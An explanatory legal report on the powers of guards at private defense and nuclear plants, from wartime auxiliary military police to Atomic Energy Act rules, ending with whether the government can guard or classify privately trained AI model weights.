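Private plants had their strongest armed protection during the Second World War, when the Army enrolled company guards as auxiliaries to its military police. Today, contractors that hold military weapons must follow stricter security rules than those that hold only secrets, although their guards gain no special powers. In an emergency, the military can take temporary control of private land and post its own troops there. The wartime arrangement and the weapons rules had little to do with secrecy, which is only one possible reason for using the emergency power.

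### Soldiers at factories after Pearl Harbor

Before the United States entered World War II, the War Department wanted owners, cities and states to guard factories. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, argued in 1941 that soldiers were expensive and not especially efficient plant guards. They had no training as watchmen and tended to be too young and impulsive for the job. He also expected that once the Army guarded some plants, every owner would ask for troops.

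This policy broke down after the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Ten days later, about 48,000 Army troops and 13,500 members of the State Guards were protecting sites around the country. Four of the seven infantry regiments in southern California were on guard duty when they should have been training.

President Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8972* (1941) authorized the secretaries of war and the navy to post military guards and take "other appropriate measures" to protect defense material, premises and utilities. He issued it five days after Pearl Harbor, citing the danger that sabotage would reduce war production. The order was meant to prevent "injury or destruction" and does not mention secrets or theft. It left investigations of sabotage to the FBI.

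The Army soon withdrew most of its combat troops from guard duty, except on the Pacific coast. It formed new military police battalions, but used them mainly to guard public works and large installations such as ports. For factories, it turned to the guards the companies already employed.

### The auxiliary military police

The Army began enrolling these guards as auxiliary military police in the summer of 1942, and by 1943 there were as many as 200,000 of them. One of the best descriptions of their position is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. E. C. Atkins & Co.* (1947), a case about whether they could bargain through a union.

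Atkins made saws, tools and armor plate at two plants in Indianapolis, where it had more than 1,200 production and maintenance workers. It employed about six guards before it took on war work. The War Department then required 64. Atkins recruited the extra guards and paid their wages without government reimbursement. The Court treated the requirement as an ordinary condition of a contract that Atkins had chosen to sign, no different from a requirement to hire more chemists.

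Each guard signed an agreement with the United States, promising to support and defend the Constitution and carry out his duties faithfully. He also acknowledged that he was subject to military law while he held the job. A court-martial could try him if no other punishment would be effective. It could fine or suspend him, but could not take away his pay as it could a soldier's. If a guard refused to sign, the company could keep him only until it found a replacement.

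The company supplied the guards' uniforms and weapons. The guards wore armbands marked "Auxiliary Military Police," saluted Army officers and could arrest anyone in the plants. This power of arrest may have been much wider than that of private guards today, but the Court mentioned it only in a footnote and did not discuss what offenses it covered or how much force the guards could use.

In an emergency, the guards also had to help soldiers protect the plant and its surroundings, and the Army could call on them for emergencies elsewhere. A plant might then have lost some of its guards when it most needed them.

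The Army had little to do with the guards day to day. Its officers were formally in command at all times, but they worked through the company's management except at drill and in emergencies. Drill could take no more than an hour a week unless management agreed to more. The officer responsible for the Atkins guards was in Cincinnati and also oversaw other plants. He sent the chief guards only three orders, all general ones for the whole district. The chief guards, civilians recruited by Atkins, gave all the specific orders. But the Army could veto the hiring or firing of a guard.

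The Army's regulations called for protection "against sabotage, espionage, and natural hazards," but the Army chose plants for their importance to the war effort, whether or not the company held secrets.

### Why the guards were still company employees

The Atkins guards voted for a union in 1943, but the company refused to bargain with it, arguing that it was not really their employer. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, with three justices dissenting. The company still controlled wages, hours and promotions, and the Army had taken over only the powers it needed for a fairly limited military program. The result could have been different if the Army had taken control of everything an employer normally decides.

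On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Labor Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* (1947), about guards at the Otis steel works in Cleveland. The guards had chosen a union that also represented the production workers. A lower court feared that in a dispute the guards might have to choose between the union and their duties to the company and the Army. The Supreme Court allowed the arrangement as long as the guards bargained as a separate group, which was also the War Department's policy. Four justices dissented.

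By then, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, had certified unions for militarized guards in more than 105 cases. It told the Court it had no indication of harm to the war effort in any of them. This is some evidence that part-military guards could work for private employers without serious conflicts of loyalty, although the Board was defending its own decisions.

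### Police powers from a city

The Cleveland guards also had authority from the city. The company and the Board agreed that the city had commissioned them as private policemen both before and after their time as military auxiliaries, so they had "the legal powers of peace officers" inside the works. Another passage of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion puts their deputization after the military period, which is hard to reconcile with the agreed facts.

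The city did this because the site, where about 4,700 people worked, was too large for the ordinary police to patrol. For many years, the company's guards had enforced the law inside the works and done much of the firefighting. They were public officers when they acted as police, but the company still paid them and set their hours. Their captain answered to company executives and was also a deputy sheriff.

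The Court called it common practice for cities and counties to give private guards police powers. A plant could therefore have guards with more authority than an ordinary citizen in peacetime, even without a defense contract, but only if a city or county was willing to trust a private company with those powers.

The Army's program at the Cleveland works lasted from August 5, 1942 to May 29, 1944. The Atkins guards left military status early in 1944. Neither opinion explains why the guards' military status ended, but it was probably in large part because the Army had become much less worried after 1942 about enemy attacks on the United States. In Cleveland, the number of guards and their duties stayed the same afterward. Atkins had only 11 watchmen by February 1946, and Indianapolis had sworn them in as deputy policemen.

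### Contractors with weapons and explosives

A company that makes or stores conventional weapons for the military must follow a separate set of security rules, the Department of Defense's *Physical Security of Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives* (2012, last amended 2020). The manual sorts the more sensitive items into four risk categories, with Category I the most sensitive, based on how useful they would be to a thief, how much damage they could do, and how easily a thief could adapt and carry them. A heavy machine gun is in Category II, and so is its receiver, the central part of the gun, when stored on its own.

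The manual applies to companies through their contracts. DFARS's *223.7201 Policy*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, applies the manual when the government gives a contractor weapons or when the contractor develops, makes or buys them mainly for the Pentagon's use. The Pentagon can leave it out of contracts for commercial products or for work in government-owned ammunition plants. If the Navy lent Larkfield two live missiles for testing a new sensor, the manual would normally apply because the missiles would be government property, even if nothing about them was classified.

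The contract then includes a standard clause, DFARS's *Safeguarding Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives* (2023), which identifies the weapons by name and category. Larkfield would have to let DCSA's inspectors in at all reasonable times, include the same terms in any subcontract for the weapons, and tell DCSA about the subcontract within ten days.

Some of these rules are stricter than those for classified material:

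| | Classified material | Sensitive weapons and explosives |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the level of protection | Harm from disclosure | Usefulness to a thief, destructive effect, adaptability and portability |
| Longest normal alarm response | 5, 15 or 30 minutes, where the rules require an alarm | 15 minutes |
| After a forced entry | An inquiry, then a report to DCSA if it confirms loss or compromise; a report to the FBI if there may have been espionage or sabotage | Immediate notice to local police and the FBI; a report to DCSA within 72 hours |
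| DCSA reviews | General baseline of every 12 or 18 months | Every year, plus a survey before the contract |

The entries on annual inspections and surveys come from DCSA and apply to plants that contractors both own and operate. A yearly visit is a noticeably stronger check than ordinary cleared facilities seem to get on average.

The manual also requires alarms to sound at a station that can directly send "an armed police or security response force." A plant outside a military base can connect its alarms to the local police or to a commercial station that can direct an immediate response. Part 117, by contrast, allows an unarmed employee to answer some alarms.

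Buildings for weapons can be stronger too. One armory vault that the Department of Defense accepts for storing its own arms must resist an attack with tools for 15 minutes, which is also the maximum response time. That is long enough for responders to arrive only if the alarm sounds when the attack begins. Motion detectors inside the vault may not detect someone still cutting through the wall, so the manual suggests adding vibration sensors where practical.

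#### What the guards may do

None of this gives a contractor's guards federal authority to arrest or shoot anyone. The contract clause and the manual both leave the company responsible for complying with federal, state and local law, including licensing rules. Even for the military's own stores of Category II weapons, the manual requires daily checks by armed security personnel only where the local jurisdiction allows them. A guard would have the same powers under state law whether a thief had taken one of Larkfield's missiles or a laptop.

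The Pentagon can require a company to have better locks, alarms and responders because the company agrees to these in its contract. The contract cannot give a guard new powers over a thief, who is not a party to it. The wartime guards also worked at plants with government contracts, but their Army role came from the president's order.

#### Weapons that are also classified

A company that holds a classified weapon must have a clearance. If the weapon falls into one of the four risk categories, the company stores and ships it under the arms manual. Otherwise, the ordinary rules for classified material apply. The extra protection therefore depends on what someone could do with the weapon. A classified component that a thief could not use as a weapon might get only the ordinary protection, even if a foreign intelligence service badly wanted it.

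### Military control of private land

The military can sometimes use troops to protect classified material on private land. If an Air Force jet with a secret radar crashes in a farmer's field, for example, the Air Force still owns the wreck. The senior military representative at the scene can declare a national defense area around it, put up a barrier and warning signs, and have armed troops keep people out.

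Pentagon policy allows such an area only in response to an emergency, and only to protect classified defense information or Defense Department equipment and material. The military seeks the landowner's consent when it can. If the landowner refuses, the military sets the area's size and shape based on military necessity.

The usual legal basis for national defense areas is section 797 of title 50 of the United States Code, which began as part of the Internal Security Act of 1950. It allows up to a year in prison for willfully breaking certain security rules for defense property. The arms manual cites the section as commanders' authority to make and enforce rules at military installations. The section does not mention national defense areas, but it covers property in the Defense Department's custody. The argument is presumably that the emergency temporarily places the land around the wreck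 in the department's custody.

In practice, the power is mainly for crashed aircraft and accidents involving weapons in transit. Troops who guard a wreck are protecting the military's own property, so they generally do not violate the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law. Once they have removed the wreck and anything secret, the area is no longer needed and the landowner gets the land back.

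This makes the power a poor fit for everyday security at a cleared plant. Secret files in Larkfield's approved storage room are where they are supposed to be, so there is no emergency. If someone steals them from the building, surrounding it with troops would do little to recover them. Permanent military control of the plant would also look much more like taking private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The Army would also face Marshall's old problem of using soldiers as watchmen.

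In 2025, the Pentagon also used the name "national defense area" for long strips of land along the Mexican border, where troops could temporarily detain trespassers. These areas are not a precedent for stationing troops at a private company, and they don't contradict the emergency rule, even though the government planned for them to last years. They were on federal land that the government had attached to existing military bases, and their purpose was border control.

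### How much depended on secrecy

Secrecy alone is enough only for the national defense area, where a few classified papers in a wreck could justify keeping people out. Those papers belong to the government and have ended up somewhere they were not supposed to be. The military can also declare a national defense area to protect unclassified equipment.

The wartime program was meant to keep factories running. Atkins had more than ten times its peacetime number of guards because it made armor plate that the Army needed, whether or not a spy could have learned anything from it. The arms rules depend on the harm stolen weapons could do, so they can apply to an unclassified missile but not to a classified document.

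Local government has also granted police powers for reasons unrelated to defense. Cleveland gave them to the steel company's guards because the works were too large for the city's police. This is the only one of these arrangements that gave private guards at an ordinary plant stronger legal powers in peacetime, and it required neither a federal security program nor anything secret.

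## Why do guards at nuclear sites have wider powers?

Guards at nuclear sites have wider powers because Congress provided for them in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs nuclear weapons and materials. Section 161k lets the Department of Energy arm its contractors' guards, who can then make arrests under federal law. Section 161A lets guards at some private nuclear plants carry weapons that other laws would forbid. A facility clearance does not grant any of these powers. The limits on them suggest that Congress and the agencies worried most about what someone could do with stolen uranium or plutonium.

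### Arms and arrest at Energy Department sites

The Energy Department owns the laboratories and factories that design and build American nuclear weapons, but companies run most of them, and the guards usually work for a contractor. Like the guard at Larkfield, they are private employees.

Section 161k, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the government arm a contractor's guards if they protect "property under the jurisdiction of the United States." The property must be at, or in transit to or from, a facility that the government owns or has under contract. The text gives this authority to "the Commission," meaning the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in 1974. The Secretary of Energy now holds it for the department's sites, according to a Department of Energy (2015) notice.

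A guard armed in this way can arrest someone without a warrant for a federal offense committed in his presence. He can also arrest someone he has reasonable grounds to believe has committed or is committing a federal felony. The second power protects him if he is reasonably mistaken about whether a felony occurred, which California's rule on private arrests does not.

The power to arrest has narrow limits. A contractor's guard can arrest a suspect only if the suspect is in the area of the offense or in direct flight from it. The guard can use this power only to enforce the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act and laws about federal property in the custody of the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or their contractors.

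The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (Part 1047) lists the crimes for which the Energy Department's guards can make arrests, including sabotage, theft of government property and forgery of official passes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, guards can also arrest people for trespassing on the department's installations or for illegally passing on Restricted Data, the nuclear information that the Act protects.

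Sections 793 and 794, the main espionage laws, are not on the list. A guard who catches a spy with ordinary classified papers would probably have to arrest him for stealing government property. To arrest someone for a crime not on the list, a guard needs other authority, such as the state's rules on private arrests or being deputized by the U.S. Marshals Service. Contractors' guards also cannot use Part 1047 to arrest someone for assaulting a federal officer, because the department reserves that power for guards who are federal employees.

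After an arrest, the guard must hand the suspect to federal agents or local police as soon as practicable. He should not question the suspect in the meantime unless those agents or police authorize it or there is an urgent reason, such as the need to locate a bomb.

### When those guards may shoot

Part 1047 applies to guards who protect nuclear weapons, nuclear material, classified matter and related property. They may use deadly force only in extreme necessity, when lesser means have failed or are not reasonable, and only for one of these purposes:

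- to protect the guard from imminent death or serious injury;
- to prevent a serious offense that puts somebody else in the same danger;
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon;
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, where there is at least a Category II quantity, the second highest of four categories;
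- to catch someone who has committed one of these offenses, or who is escaping with a weapon or otherwise seriously threatens people's lives.

These guards protect classified matter, but they may not shoot someone merely to stop its theft. If the man from Larkfield's loading door instead broke into a weapons laboratory and walked off, unarmed, with a drive of Secret files, a guard could order him to stop, chase him and use reasonable force to arrest him. The guard could not shoot him merely to save the drive, even if he was getting away. The guard could shoot as a last resort if the man were carrying off plutonium from a store with a Category II quantity.

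The Energy Department's rule on deadly force is stricter than some state laws. A private guard at Larkfield's Texas branch might be justified in shooting a burglar who runs off with company property. Part 1047 does not authorize guards at Pantex, the department's nuclear weapons plant in Texas, to shoot for that reason, even if the property is a classified document.

According to a footnote in Part 1047, the department considers the listed offenses, including the theft of weapons and nuclear material, to pose a significant threat of death or serious injury. This partly explains why guards at nuclear sites have wider powers, since a thief with enough plutonium is dangerous even if he has no gun and has not threatened anyone. A stolen document could also lead to deaths, for example by exposing a weakness in a submarine, but the link is less direct and a guard could rarely judge it in the moment.

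The department's rules for guarding oil support this explanation. The department also has armed guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of arrest authority* (2025), those guards may use deadly force only to protect themselves or other people from imminent death or serious injury. They may not use it simply to protect the oil, even though the oil is valuable federal property that matters in a war.

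### Heavier weapons at private plants

Most nuclear power plants belong to utilities and other private companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate federal agency, licenses these plants and the private plants that make nuclear fuel. Section 161A applies to these licensees and deals with weapons.

According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can allow a licensee's guards, including guard company employees, to have machine guns, short-barreled rifles and large magazines. The permission overrides the federal ban on newly made machine guns for private buyers and any state or local law that forbids the weapons. Congress added this power in 2005, and it took effect in 2009, when the Commission issued guidelines.

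The Commission must decide that the guards need the weapons for their official duties. Each guard must complete the required training in firearms and tactics and pass a background check based on fingerprints. The guards must also be protecting either a licensee's facility that the Commission has designated, or radioactive material "or other property" that the Commission considers significant to national defense or public health and safety. The property can be in transit.

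Section 161A can allow a guard to have a new machine gun that federal law would otherwise deny him, but it does not give him a power of arrest or a new right to shoot. He could still have only a private person's power to arrest. Licensees must apply for the permission under the "enhanced weapons" section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (2026), usually called Part 73.

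### One plant, two sets of rules

Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers from highly enriched uranium. Its owner, BWX Technologies, has a similar plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. Both are private plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A foreign government or a terrorist group might want to steal the Erwin plant's uranium or its secrets, since the design of naval fuel is classified.

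The Commission regulates classified information under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* (2026), or Part 95, and uranium under a separate set of rules, Part 73.

Part 95 would be familiar to Larkfield, because it has much the same requirements for a facility clearance. If another agency has already cleared the company, the Commission can accept that clearance. Part 95 covers only Confidential and Secret information, because licensees may not receive Top Secret information under their licenses.

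Part 95 is stricter than the ordinary contractor rules in one respect. It defines a vault as a windowless room that can delay an intruder until responders capable of preventing the theft arrive. The construction rules for Larkfield's storage room require no such delay. But instead of a vault, a company can use an approved filing cabinet or a "vault-type room," which needs only a combination lock on the door and an alarm that detects anyone who gets in.

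Part 95 also does not require armed guards. Its "protective personnel" can be guards, watchmen or anyone else whose job is to protect classified matter. Under Part 73's definitions, guards carry guns but watchmen don't have to.

Part 73 bases a plant's security on a "design basis threat," the Commission's description of the attackers that the plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes a well-trained group, willing to kill and to die, that may have automatic weapons and help from an employee. The Commission keeps the more specific details secret. A plant can use the description to work out how many guards it needs and where to put them, and inspectors can stage mock attacks to test its defense.

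Part 73 also requires plants with large quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium to have a tactical response team of at least five people available at the facility, supported by other armed guards. Together they must be able to delay attackers until outside help arrives.

| | Classified documents at Erwin | Highly enriched uranium at Erwin |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Part 95, alongside Part 117 | Part 73 |
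| Main danger | Unauthorized disclosure | Theft or sabotage |
| Attacker the plant must defeat | Not specified | An armed, trained group, possibly with inside help |
| People on site | Unarmed watchmen are acceptable | A tactical team of at least five, plus other armed guards |
| How the government tests protection | Security reviews at irregular intervals | Inspections that include mock attacks |

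The armed team is at Erwin because of the uranium. Part 73 requires the team while the uranium is there, even if the government declassifies every drawing. If the company shipped all the uranium away and kept the classified drawings, Part 95 would still apply, but Part 73 would no longer require the team. In practice the guards also protect the drawings, since a burglar has to get past the same fences to reach them.

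The Erwin guards differ from those at Larkfield mostly in numbers, weapons, training and planning, and less in their legal powers. Part 73 requires the company to instruct them to use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others. State law generally allows such force anyway.

Section 161k could perhaps give these guards wider powers. The uranium presumably belongs to the government, and the plant works under government contracts, so the uranium might count as property under US jurisdiction at a facility "contracted to the United States." But an agency would have to authorize the guards under that section, and Part 1047's rules on force apply only to guards whom the Energy Department has armed.

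#### The Commission's proposed changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems to regard its rules for classified information, Part 95, as largely a copy of the ordinary ones, Part 117. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule the Commission proposed in June, notes that companies cleared by the Commission must follow both. It would delete much of Part 95 as duplication, including the section on security clearances for protective personnel.

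The Commission estimates that the changes to Part 95 would save all affected companies a total of two hours of paperwork a year, while the changes to Part 73 would save more than 25,000 hours. The proposal would also reduce the required number of tactical drills and mock attacks at power reactors, on the grounds that existing plants have long experience. The Commission asks whether new reactors, which lack that experience, should get the same relief.

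Public comments on the rule closed on July 27, 2026, and it was probably still pending in early October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the Commission called a different rule, on reusing test data, its "first major change" to reactor regulations since the president ordered it to speed up licensing.

### The break-in at Y-12

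Guards with more weapons and powers than Larkfield's can still fail badly. Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the Energy Department's main store of highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three Plowshares activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and walked up to the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on the outer wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with hammers.

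A contractor's armed guards protected the site. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that the activists had set off alarms, but that the guards were used to false alarms and did not respond properly. A camera that could have shown the breach had been out of order for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

Wider powers would not have helped at Y-12, which lacked a working camera and somebody who took the alarm seriously. The guards could already arrest trespassers, and Part 1047 already let them shoot if necessary to prevent the theft or sabotage of the uranium. The activists did not resist when a guard finally reached them, so he had no need to shoot anyone.

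The break-in is weaker evidence about whether thieves could have taken any uranium. The activists never got inside the building, which had thick concrete walls, and they had no equipment to break in. A better-equipped group would still have had a head start, because the guards are supposed to be on their way while the walls delay the attackers.

The company that managed Y-12 ended the guard company's contract. A jury convicted the activists of sabotage and of damaging government property, but an appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions in 2015 because sabotage requires an intent to interfere with the national defense, which the activists did not have. The guards could arrest them for other crimes, including trespass, without having to decide whether they had that intent.

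### AI models on Energy Department land

In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced an agreement to run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. OpenAI supplied the model's weights that year, and the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network so that scientists could use the model in nuclear weapons research.

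That copy of the weights is now on a site with armed guards who have federal powers of arrest. How far those powers protect it depends partly on what a thief takes:

- **A drive from the supercomputer.** The hardware belongs to the government, so a guard can arrest the thief for stealing government property.
- **A copy on the thief's own drive.** The weights may still belong to OpenAI, and the government still has everything it had before. Theft of government property is a less certain basis for an arrest. If the thief is an outsider, the guard can arrest him for trespass instead, but an employee may have had every right to be in the room.

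In either case, the guard could not shoot an unarmed thief just to stop him from leaving. Part 1047 does not list weights among the things guards may use deadly force to protect. It does not list classified information either, so classifying the weights would not change this.

The guards at Los Alamos also protect only the copy of a model that is kept there. OpenAI has to keep its models on other computers to serve its customers, and a thief could try to steal the weights from those computers instead. Moving a model to a weapons laboratory therefore helps most if the laboratory has the only copy. That could make sense for a model that a company has decided not to release, but not for a commercial product.

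#### Private data centers on federal sites

The Energy Department also wants private companies to build AI data centers on its land. In July 2025 it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It began asking developers for proposals later that year. Under the basic plan, the government provides the land, and companies pay for and operate the data centers and their power supplies.

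A data center at one of these sites might not get the same protection as the uranium, despite the site's long history of nuclear work. At Oak Ridge, for example, the department's land covers tens of thousands of acres, and Y-12 takes up only a small part. A data center could be on the same federal reservation and still be several miles from Y-12's fences and guards.

Section 161k does not require the department to guard a tenant's property, but it might permit the department to do so. The land belongs to the United States, and the law refers to property under US "jurisdiction," which could be broader than property the government owns. It is less clear whether a private data center on leased land is a facility "owned by or contracted to the United States." That could depend heavily on the terms of the lease and on any government work in the building.

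Even if the department armed the guards, their powers of arrest would suit the job poorly. They could enforce the Atomic Energy Act's ban on trespass if it covered the leased land. But apart from the Act's own offenses, they could make arrests for the crimes on Part 1047's list only if those crimes involved federal property in the custody of the department or its contractors. If a visitor to the data center stole a company-owned server holding the company's weights, the guards would probably have to rely on state law, like the guards at Larkfield.

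More likely, the tenant would hire its own guards, with ordinary state licenses, and call the site's guards or the local sheriff if it needed help. The lease would have to specify who responds and how quickly. Otherwise, the tenant could have no more armed protection than an office park, despite being surrounded by federal land.

A nuclear reactor next to the data center could change this somewhat. Some developers want reactors to supply their electricity, and if the Commission licensed one, it could allow the reactor's guards to have machine guns under section 161A. Those guards would be there to protect the reactor, but if the same company owned the reactor and the weights, "other property" might in theory cover the weights too, provided the Commission found them significant to national defense. However, section 161A lets the Commission authorize weapons only in carrying out its own duties,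 which concern nuclear energy, so it would probably be reluctant to apply the section to model weights.

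## Can the government classify or control weights that a company made itself?

The government probably cannot classify weights that a company trained with its own money and without classified data. It can classify weights that a company trains for it, and Congress could pass a law covering dangerous weights regardless of who made them. Export controls can also apply to unclassified weights, and the Commerce Department used them to restrict two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026. Those controls limit who may receive a model, but they do not appear to have required any American developer to guard its facilities.

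### The ownership test

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classification. No later president seems to have replaced it or changed its basic test. An official can classify information only if all of these are true:

- the official has the authority to classify;
- the US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it;
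- it falls into one of the order's categories, such as weapons systems or scientific matters related to national security;
- its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

The weights of a frontier model could probably meet the last two conditions. The obstacle is the second.

Regulating weights would not by itself bring them under the government's "control" as classification orders define the term. Executive Order 12958, an earlier White House order on classification, defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it, and the current order uses the same definition. An agency that had no part in training a model did not originate its weights.

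Suppose Larkfield wants a model that can recognize submarines from underwater sound. The Navy's power to classify the weights depends on how Larkfield gets the model.

| Origin of the model | What the Navy can classify |
|---|---|
| Larkfield trains it with its own money, on recordings it made or bought | Nothing |
| The Navy pays Larkfield to train it | The weights |
| Larkfield takes a commercial model and trains it further on classified recordings | The new weights, but not the original ones |
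| Larkfield trains it privately, and the Navy tests it on classified recordings | The test findings, but not the weights |

Larkfield's facility clearance makes no difference in the first case. Under the operating manual for contractors, information that a company develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company already had access to, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The Navy could buy the model and then classify it, but it could not classify the model merely because a foreign navy would want a copy. The same is true of OpenAI's or Google's weights, even if they are more dangerous than most Secret documents.

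When the Navy pays for the training, Larkfield produces the weights for the government, even if the contract lets Larkfield keep commercial rights. An agency that only pays for its staff to use an existing chatbot has not had the model produced for it. A mixed case would be harder, for example if a developer spent billions of dollars on a model and an agency paid a small sum to add one feature. The order does not specify how large the government's share has to be, so the contract would need to settle in advance whether the weights count as produced for the government.

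Further training on classified data changes the weights, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on. Larkfield would therefore have to treat the new weights as classified unless an official decided otherwise, and it could not add the improvements to a product it sells to the public. Some training methods leave the original weights alone and put the changes in a small separate file. In that case, only the small file and any copy that combines it with the original weights need to be classified, and the commercial model's developer can keep selling the original.

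The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, began testing an Anthropic model for nuclear weapons knowledge in 2024. Government testers produce the findings of such tests, so an official can classify them. In Larkfield's case, the Navy might classify the fact that the model can detect a certain submarine at a certain distance. That wouldn't make Larkfield's weights the government's information. Officials might argue that the weights reveal the secret, because anyone who stole them would have the same ability, but that argument is about the damage a theft would do, not about whose information the weights are.

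### Contracts and patents

A contract is the simplest way to meet the ownership test, and it works best when the government pays for a model from the start. For an existing model, the developer would have to give the government some ownership or control. It has little reason to do so, because it could then no longer keep the weights on ordinary cloud servers or let people without clearances work with them. The developer would more likely offer to train a separate model for the government and keep its commercial one out of the contract.

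Relations between the government and a developer can also break down. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Security rules that depended on Anthropic's defense contracts would then have had a weak basis.

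The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain defense orders and fill them before other orders. However, companies can generally refuse orders for things they do not supply, and the government's right to have an order filled does not make it the owner of the weights.

Patent law gives the government a more unusual power to keep inventions secret, even ones it doesn't own and didn't pay for. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Several thousand of these orders are in force. Each lasts up to a year but can be renewed, and violating one can bring two years in prison.

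A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. An application has to explain the invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it, so a company that relies on secrecy has little reason to file one for its weights. A list of learned numbers is probably not patentable anyway. A secrecy order could cover a new training method that a developer tried to patent, and a foreign intelligence service might find that method useful, but the application would not normally contain any weights.

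### A law modeled on Restricted Data

Congress can remove the ownership test by statute, as it did for nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data means all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who produced the data, though it excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. A physicist who works out a bomb design on her own could be holding Restricted Data, which is why people often call such data "born secret."

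The Energy Department used this power in 2001 to classify parts of SILEX, a laser uranium-enrichment process that an Australian company had developed for commercial use. The ordinary ownership test would have been a serious obstacle to classifying it.

Some weights might already be covered. If a model could give reliable and detailed instructions for designing a nuclear weapon, the Energy Department could argue that its weights are data "concerning" weapon design. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court. It would be awkward to make, because the same weights would also hold unrelated material, such as French grammar, with no clear way to separate it from the weapons information. The argument would not apply to a model whose main danger is hacking.

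A new law could create a category for weights, defined by the computing power used in training or by results on government tests. But Congress had an easier task when it created the Restricted Data category in 1946. The government had built the bomb itself, the same law gave it ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it, and there was no atomic industry with millions of customers. A law on weights would affect companies that already serve millions of people and employ foreign researchers who could not easily get clearances.

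The law might also become outdated quickly. A nuclear weapon design can stay dangerous for decades, but a rival may train an equally capable model within months. Classifying the older model would then do much less good, but it would still burden the developer.

Even a law that made weights born secret would not by itself authorize anyone to carry weapons to guard them. Guards at nuclear sites get their powers from separate sections of the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress would have to pass similar provisions for weights.

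### Free speech and United States v. Progressive

A law that stopped a company from publishing its own information would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no clearance and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

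Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. Courts rarely allow the government to block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to allow it for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article was different because the Pentagon Papers were mostly historical. In addition, no statute had specifically authorized the government to block them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act allowed injunctions to protect Restricted Data. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

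The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, so the case is a weak precedent. It shows that one judge accepted the idea of born-secret information when the subject was the hydrogen bomb.

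Weights are in some ways easier to keep secret than the bomb principle in Morland's article, which several people could work out independently. Nobody can reconstruct a particular model's weights by reading and thinking, so an outsider would have to steal a copy or train their own model.

Publishing weights is also less clearly speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. People can't read weights the way they read source code, but researchers do study them, so a developer could argue that publishing them is scientific communication. The government would reply that it is restricting what the file does, not any idea it expresses.

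This dispute matters most for developers that want to publish their weights. A developer that already keeps its weights secret would have a weaker objection to a rule that only required it to guard them well, though its objection would be stronger if the rule also stopped its researchers from publishing papers about how they trained the model.

### Compensation for the owner

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. That case concerned the government's use and disclosure of a company's data. Classification would instead keep the weights secret, and the developer would mainly lose the business it could no longer do with them.

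Whether that loss was a taking would depend on how severe the restrictions were. If the developer only had to store its weights in a guarded building, a court would probably treat the rule as ordinary regulation, even if compliance was expensive. A law that limited a commercial model to cleared users would be much closer to a taking, because it could destroy most of the model's value. The government could still argue that companies in a dangerous industry should expect strict regulation.

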